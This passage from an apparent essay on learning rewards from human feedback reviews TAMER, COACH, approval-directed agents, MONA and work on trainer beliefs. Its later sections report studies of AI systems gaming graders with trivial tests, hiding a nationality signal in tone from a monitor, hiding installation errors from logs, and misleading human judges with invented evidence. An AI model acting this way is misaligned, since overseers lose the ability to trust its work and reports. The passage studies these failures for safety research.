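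The problem is worse if the reward for an action can depend on where it leads. In the flat, crossing from the cold room has always led to the warm room, so Ana has never judged a failed attempt. Her past feedback would be the same whether she valued a failed push at a jammed door at −1, −50 or +50. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such rewards, even exact Q-values place no constraint on an action's average reward wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of its outcomes. Assuming that a push has the same reward whether or not the door opens would remove this ambiguity, but feedback from a flat with a working door could not confirm the assumption.

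### Mistaking advantages for rewards

A designer may mistake a learned advantage function for a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) studies this mistake in systems that learn from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. Such systems usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. The alternative assumption is that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages.

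The two models make opposite predictions about which clip Ana will prefer. The usual model predicts that she will tend to prefer the clip of the robot sitting in the cold room, which has a reward of 0, to the clip of it crossing, which has a reward of −1. The regret model predicts that she will tend to prefer crossing, because crossing has an advantage of 0 and sitting has an advantage of −0.8. According to Knox and colleagues, earlier work found that the regret model fitted real people's choices better.

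If people judge by regret but the learner assumes total reward, the reward function it learns is roughly the optimal advantage function. This amounts to setting V to zero everywhere and treating Ana as if she only disliked breaking habits. In the original world, this does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best reward available in every state is then 0, so no policy can earn a total above 0, and the only way to earn 0 is to take a best action at every step. This holds for any discount factor. Learning is also faster, because the immediate reward already reflects the long-run consequences. But at the rerouted junction, the learner would still go left, whichever reward Ana had.

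Learned advantages are never exact, and the errors can be serious when the robot adds them up. Adding the same number to every prediction does not change the comparison between two clips of equal length, so the data do not determine the zero point. If the predictions around some loop add up to more than zero, that loop is a positive reward cycle and the robot will never finish. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the robot will try to finish even when it ought to keep going.

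Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared a learner that treated the predictions as rewards with one that took the action with the highest prediction. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sums around loops correctly indicated which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both learners were close to optimal. A program that followed the regret model made all the choices between clips, so the runs show the consequences of the mistake but not how often people's choices would lead to it.

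Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0, moved the predictions closer to the correct zero point. But if the predictions are advantages, it is simpler to take the action with the highest one, as TAMER does with approval. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods used to fine-tune ChatGPT and several other language models already worked this way, favouring the response with the highest score and ignoring its effect on the rest of the conversation. Ignoring later effects would be odd if the score were a reward, but it is right if the score is an advantage.

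### The planner problem applied to trainers

Real trainers do not report exact advantages, so the robot also has to work out how Ana's feedback relates to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's reward from their planner, and the same construction works for feedback.

Let a feedback rule g be a function that takes a reward function and returns the signal the trainer would give for each action, in each state, after each possible history of the robot's behaviour. The rule contains everything about the trainer except what they want, including their beliefs about the robot, their baseline and their teaching strategy. The robot observes the feedback F and has to find a pair (g, R) with g(R) = F. Every reward function R is part of such a pair, because one possible rule returns F whatever R is. Feedback alone therefore cannot rule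 out any reward function, even if the robot has seen the trainer's response to every possible way of behaving.

The degenerate explanations of behaviour have counterparts for feedback. Ana may want nothing and press the buttons by rote. She may be reporting her immediate rewards literally, or reporting their exact opposite. Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than the feedback itself, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out.

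Some of the competing explanations are ordinary. Suppose Ana gives −1 when the robot crosses from the cold room to the warm room, 0 when it stays in the cold room, +1 when it stays in the warm room and −1 when it crosses back. With γ = 0.9, all four explanations in the table predict these signals exactly.

| What Ana wants | What she expects the robot to do next | Baseline | How she uses the buttons | Best action in the cold room |
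|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossings (−1 from the cold room, −2 from the warm one) | stay where it is | 0 in the cold room, −1 in the warm one | to judge long-run value | stay |
| Warmth (+1 a moment) and few crossings (−1 each) | cross back and forth for ever | −9 in both rooms | to judge long-run value | cross |
| The same | she does not think ahead | 0 in both rooms | to report how each moment strikes her | cross |
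| Only company in the warm room (+100 a moment) | collect as much praise as it can | none | to set incentives that lead it there | cross |

In the second row, the long-run values of the four actions are −10, −9, −8 and −10, and subtracting the baseline of −9 gives the signals. In the fourth row, the signals don't resemble her reward, but they will bring a reward-maximising robot to the warm room.

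From these signals, TAMER and COACH with λ = 0 would both learn to stay in the cold room, while E-COACH with γ = 0.9 would learn to cross. If Ana wants what the first row describes, E-COACH learns the wrong behavior. If she wants what any other row describes, TAMER and COACH do.

Further feedback could distinguish between some of these explanations, but only with assumptions about how Ana's habits work. If the second row describes Ana, her signals for crossing should improve once she notices that the robot has started to settle in the warm room. If the third row describes her, her signals should stay the same, but a change in her tastes could produce the same improvement.

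The trainer's beliefs about what the robot has done also matter. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some people who watched the videos gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute the feedback to grasping instead.

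Lang and Forré treat feedback as the sum of the values of the behaviour's features, each weighted by how strongly the trainer believes the feature is present. Even a learner that has a perfect model of these beliefs may be unable to recover the value of each feature. Suppose a trainer watching videos of a hand and a ball believes that the hand has grasped the ball whenever it is near, and always gives such videos 5 points. The learner can infer only that being near and grasping are worth 5 together, so a hand that is near the ball without grasping it could have any value. The ambiguity disappears if the trainer's beliefs about different videos vary enough to separate the combinations of features that can occur.

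Teaching strategy has a similar effect, because a trainer may choose a signal for what the learner will conclude from it. *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, found that people demonstrating a goal to someone else took different paths than when they were simply doing the task, favouring paths that made the goal clearer. An observer who assumed they were only trying to reach the goal efficiently could mistake a detour for something they enjoyed.

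### What survives an unknown baseline

The robot can still learn how actions compare without a full model of Ana. Suppose her signal is Q(s,a) − b(s), where b(s) is an unknown baseline for each state. Subtracting the signals for two actions in the same state cancels the baseline and gives the exact difference in their values. If the robot also knows which policy Ana assumes it will follow afterwards, it can subtract that policy's average signal in each state to get the advantages. An unknown baseline therefore leaves the reward no more ambiguous than exact advantages do.

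If the trainer also distorts the scale, exaggerating small mistakes and playing down large ones, we can no longer recover the differences in Q from her feedback. We can still recover the order of the actions within each state, as long as a higher Q always gets a higher signal. The order is enough for TAMER, but not for a planner, which has to weigh a small mistake now against a large one later.

A wrong guess by Ana about what the robot will do next, as in the second row of the table, can also reverse the order, whatever her baseline is.

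### Treating a button press as a rational choice

To infer a reward from feedback, the learner needs an explicit model of the trainer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single form for such models, which covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, switching a robot off, and praise and punishment. In each case, the person chooses from a set of options, each of which stands for a possible robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for. This is Boltzmann rationality, which observers also use to infer rewards from behaviour.

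For praise and punishment, the options are +1 and −1. Jeon and colleagues let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the trainer had expected it to do. The probability of praise is then

P(+1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[r(did) − r(expected)])).

In the virtual dog experiment, suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, and β = 0.5. A trainer who expected the bad route praises the alright one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a trainer who expected the alright route and 8 per cent for one who expected the good route. The model thus explains why people praised the dog that had improved and scolded the one that had got worse. People also tended to scold the dog that had stayed the same, which the model explains only if they expected better than they had seen. Jeon and colleagues allow for this, since the expected behaviour need not be one the trainer has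 seen, but the robot must then guess it.

A learner that wrongly guesses which route the trainer expected can rank the routes in the wrong order. For example, the trainer might expect the dog to take the good route and scold it for taking the alright one. If the learner thinks the trainer expected the bad route, across the green tiles, it will conclude that the alright route is even worse.

The feedback also determines only the product of β and the difference in reward, so a consistent trainer with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can praise and punish at the same rates. If β could be negative, reversing its sign and the sign of every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The model's assumption that trainers are at least roughly rational when they press a button rules this out.

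Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, flashy packaging draws a shopper's attention to an expensive packet of peanuts, and they buy it without noticing a cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

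Simulations covered several versions of the error on four grids, with demonstrations instead of praise. The median loss was zero in every version, because the robot's beliefs usually changed too little to affect its behaviour. But in one version, the robot wrongly thought the person had considered the best option, and the person had also considered options unknown to the robot. Some losses in this version were about ten times the largest in the two most similar versions. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for their true reward, so the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth.

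A robot would make the same kind of error if it took Ana's silence after a mistake as a choice not to punish, when she had never thought of pressing "bad".

### How much an imperfect feedback model matters

No model of a trainer will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Most research on this concerns models of behaviour, but the results also apply to feedback when the learner infers a reward from it in the same way as it would from behaviour.

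*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model of the person is almost right. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording, which would be a strange coincidence in practice.

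Hong and colleagues also proved a limit on the error in the inferred reward. If the probabilities of a person's choices change smoothly enough with the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of those choices. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit. However, they assume that only one reward fits the data when the model is correct, so their guarantee does not help with the free values behind the advantages or with trainers whose feedback might be reversed.

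Mistaking the type of a person's bias seems to matter more than mistaking its strength. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), inference went badly wrong when people had a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better. If feedback works the same way, knowing that Ana judges the robot against a baseline may matter more than knowing exactly where the baseline is.

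*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong decision model can still return a single, well-defined reward that differs from the person's own. A designer therefore cannot rely on the result to show that the model is wrong.

Another approach is to learn the trainer's reliability and the reward together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) did this with several simulated experts who compared clips of behaviour. Each expert k has a trust value αₖ, and the probability that they prefer clip i to clip j is 1/(1 + exp(−αₖ[R(i) − R(j)])). A positive αₖ means the expert's choices follow the reward, a value near zero means they are noise, and a negative value means the learner should reverse them.

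Reversing the signs of both the reward and every trust value does not change any of these probabilities. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if the experts' comparisons overlap enough and the scale of the trust values is fixed, only this reversal and a constant added to the reward remain undetermined. They choose between the two directions by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. This assumption matters because the learned reward starts at zero and every expert starts with equal weight, so the majority determines which way the reward first moves. The trust values then diverge depending on whether each expert agrees with the learned reward. In tests where most experts were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time.

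If most of the experts shared the same mistaken view, the method would learn to reverse the judgements of the few who were right. With a single trainer such as Ana, there is no majority to determine whether her judgements should be reversed, so the designer still has to assume she is right more often than wrong.

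## Whether the trainer's approval is a good enough goal

The last premise of the argument from approval is that a learner gives the trainer what they want by choosing the most approved action in each state. That premise is false for trainers who are short-sighted, who reward where the learner is instead of what it did, or who misjudge what the learner will do next. A defender can reply that these trainers approve too hastily. If the learner aims for what the trainer would approve of on reflection, approval is itself the goal, and nobody needs to infer a reward function behind it.

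### Approval as the target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed making the trainer's approval the learner's goal in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a learner called Arthur and a trainer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to be present, and Arthur can assume that Hugh has hours to think, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

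This helps if Ana undervalues future warmth in the moment and presses "bad" when her robot leaves the cold room. After an hour's thought she would say that crossing was right, so an approval-directed robot should cross. But her hasty presses alone, however many there were, would not reveal how she would correct them. The robot also needs either a model of her haste or some examples of her considered ratings. Ana could pick a few moves at random each evening and take her time rating them, and the robot could train on those ratings alone. It would then be predicting something it can observe, though it would get far less feedback.

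Christiano also argues that approval-directed learners fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does sloppy work, whereas a learner with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it energetically and hide the problem. But Christiano concedes on Arbital that Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever is lower, his own ability or Hugh's. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. In a later version, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the learner maximises how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection". That phrase needs a formal definition, and much of the assumption about the trainer's competence is now part of its meaning.

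Approval also has to contain more than a ranking if the trainer knows something the learner is unsure of. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the learner, thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the trainer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, −100 for crossing a weak one and 0.9 for turning back, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur turns back.

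The two scales agree on which action is better when the bridge is sound, and also when it is weak. TAMER's ordering condition is therefore not enough for a learner that can't tell which situation it is in. Hugh could add the same amount to both ratings for a sound bridge without changing Arthur's choice. But he has to get the relative sizes of the mistakes right, and those are much of the information that a reward function would contain.

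### MONA: far-sighted approval, one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), on language models. At each step, the learner maximises the immediate reward plus the trainer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Like TAMER, MONA ignores later rewards, so any foresight has to come from the trainer.

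MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, through steps that only work together. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner can benefit from a first step that makes it easier to cheat on the second. MONA removes this benefit by never letting the second step's score affect how the learner learns the first.

Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but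 trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests and got high scores, but did badly on better tests that it had not seen. With MONA and the same grading, the model got lower scores during training but did better on the unseen tests.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. In the data the researchers built, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to encode it in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed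 only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA learner scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the encoding. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same.

The third environment was a small grid where the learner had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so a learner could block the camera with one box and score twice. Learners that planned far enough ahead did this, while the one-step learner pushed in a single box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the learner had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, learners with some planning horizons did well without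 cheating.

These benefits depend on the trainer approving of plans before seeing how they turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the learner went back to encoding nationality. Deep TAMER's bowling trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so they gave the kind of feedback that MONA has to exclude. Waiting did no harm in bowling because the learner could not fake a strike.

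The drawback is that the learner cannot discover good strategies that the trainer does not understand. In its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA learner would probably never have learned it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues offered the method as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

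MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A model can still flatter a user, or write a program that detects the test cases and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner keeps an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a rater expect good results. They hope single-step cheating is easier to catch, but whether it is depends on the trainer's competence.

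### When hiding an error earns more approval

More time to think does not help a trainer who lacks the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies trainers who see only part of what the learner does. In one example, the trainer sees only a log, and the learner has installed a graphics driver. The learner can now stop, try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver, or try to install it with a command that keeps any errors out of the log.

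Suppose the driver is worth 1 to the trainer, a working CUDA adds 10, a failed installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The installation has an even chance of working. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the trainer thinks the learner is equally likely to have stopped, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. That log therefore looks worth −2 on average, while a log that shows an error is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

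Hiding errors has a true average value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the trainer sees it as worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The right-hand columns of the table repeat the calculation for an installation that works only 10 per cent of the time and a trainer who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| After installing the driver | True value, even chance | Apparent value | True value, 10% chance | Apparent value |
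|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

In the first case, a learner that seeks approval hides its errors. TAMER would learn to hide them if the trainer's feedback matched the apparent values. COACH would too, because 4.5 is more than 3.5 whatever the baseline. Looking only one step ahead does not prevent this, since hiding the error takes a single action. A trainer who read the command before it ran could reject it, but only if they knew what it did.

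With these numbers, honest logging would look better only if the trainer were more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log meant a failure. But in the second case, suspicion of silent logs causes a different problem. The best action is to stop, but stopping leaves a silent log, so the learner attempts a hopeless installation instead. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the trainer sees, a learner that looks best to the trainer without being best must show at least one of them.

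The gap between appearance and truth disappears if the trainer knows exactly how the learner behaves and updates their beliefs perfectly. If the learner always hid its errors, such a trainer would read every silent log as a failure and give hiding its true value of 3. This assumes a highly competent trainer, whereas the trainers in Ho and colleagues' study struggled to judge how much even a simulated dog had changed from one day to the next.

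### Modelling what the trainer believes

A learner could instead use a model of the trainer's beliefs to correct the feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this can fail even if the model is exactly right. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the command would have hidden an error. If the trainer thinks the two cases equally likely, the learner can infer only their average value, 11, from the feedback. The true values are both 11, but 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with errors hidden would fit the feedback just as well. Under those values, hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and logging them is worth −1.5.

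The researchers tested the correction with simulated trainers in four cases where the standard method failed to choose the best action. A learner that knew the trainer's beliefs found the best action in three of them. In the fourth, the first case in the table, it still hid its errors. The feedback did not fully determine the values in that case or in one of the three successes, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also prove that when the feedback does fully determine the values, a small error in the model of the trainer's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

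In the feature-based version that Lang and Forré studied, the ambiguity disappears if the trainer's beliefs vary enough that every list of feature strengths that can occur is a weighted sum of lists the trainer has believed.

In one of their examples, a trainer reviews blocks of code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the trainer misses. If the trainer never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and the learner may conclude that they are desirable. But if the trainer notices one in another block with otherwise identical features, the learner can compare the two scores. If the trainer gives −3 to the block with the noticed vulnerability and 2 to the block with the missed one, the difference shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. The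 learner can then correct the trainer's mistake and value both blocks at −3.

The trainer can be wrong sometimes, but the learner has to know when. In this example, it must know that the trainer saw one vulnerability and missed the other. It can't infer this from the scores alone, because a trainer who saw both but preferred the second block for some other reason could give the same scores.

An exact model of someone's beliefs is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré also considered looser ones. A looser model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity under a covering model, the inferred values are correct. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the learner may need more varied feedback.

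Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. The designer would still have to assume that the resulting model covers the trainer's beliefs. A model with the single feature "goodness" can always reproduce the trainer's actual values and feedback, but the designer would already need to know how good everything is to write it down.

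### Approval and correctness in language models

The gap between approval and correctness also appears with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to get high scores from an automatic stand-in for human ratings. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program.

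The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the judges.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
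|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, yet often passed all the tests the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that training on the scores caused the problem.

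Several people with no time limit determined the correct answers to the reading questions, so a defender of considered approval could argue that the hasty judges were wrong in the way Christiano's proposal would predict. But the ratings behind the first row also came from people with no time limit, and the model learned to exploit an imperfect copy of them. Giving trainers longer to think is therefore not enough if the learner can find the mistakes in its own predictions of what they would say.

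In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues found a similar gap between score and correctness in a programming task, though their grader was a language model. MONA reduced the gap because cheating in that task took two steps. MONA could not have helped in Wen and colleagues' tasks, where each answer is a single step.

### Changing the trainer instead of the model

Designers can also try to make people fit the feedback model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of short paths in a delivery game. They taught everyone the game's rewards, such as −1 for each move and +50 for reaching the destination. They then tried to get some to judge paths by total reward and others by regret, the shortfall from the best possible decisions.

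Showing people either the total reward or the regret for each path shifted their choices towards the intended model in both groups, each of about 40 people. This would not work in practice, because the designer would already need to know the reward function. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked for both models, with 10 people in each group. When people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, it worked for total reward but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. The untrained group's choices in the new game also fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

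The easiest method was to change the question people were asked. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved them towards judging by total reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, although these groups had only nine people each. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people significantly towards judging by regret. Cederborg and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they told teachers what their silence would mean.

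Better agreement with the model usually led to better learned rewards. One exception was people who had learned to judge by total reward. They did so, but the rewards inferred from their choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems with the total-reward model, which can leave the reward undetermined even when a trainer follows the model closely.

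The researchers had taught all these people the rewards, so the experiments tested whether people can turn preferences they already know into a particular kind of feedback, but not whether they know what they want or can tell what the learner has done. Someone who had learned to add up rewards perfectly but thought there was an even chance that the learner had simply stopped would still prefer the silent log to the one with an error. The study also used comparisons between paths, so it is unclear how well the same training would work for people pressing "good" and "bad" as a learner acts.

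Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting more than one kind of feedback. For example, a person comparing lottery tickets by total reward would prefer a winning ticket to a losing one, but the same person judging by regret would say that buying either was a mistake. A learner with both judgments knows more about what the person wants than it would with only one, as long as it knows which standard each one used.
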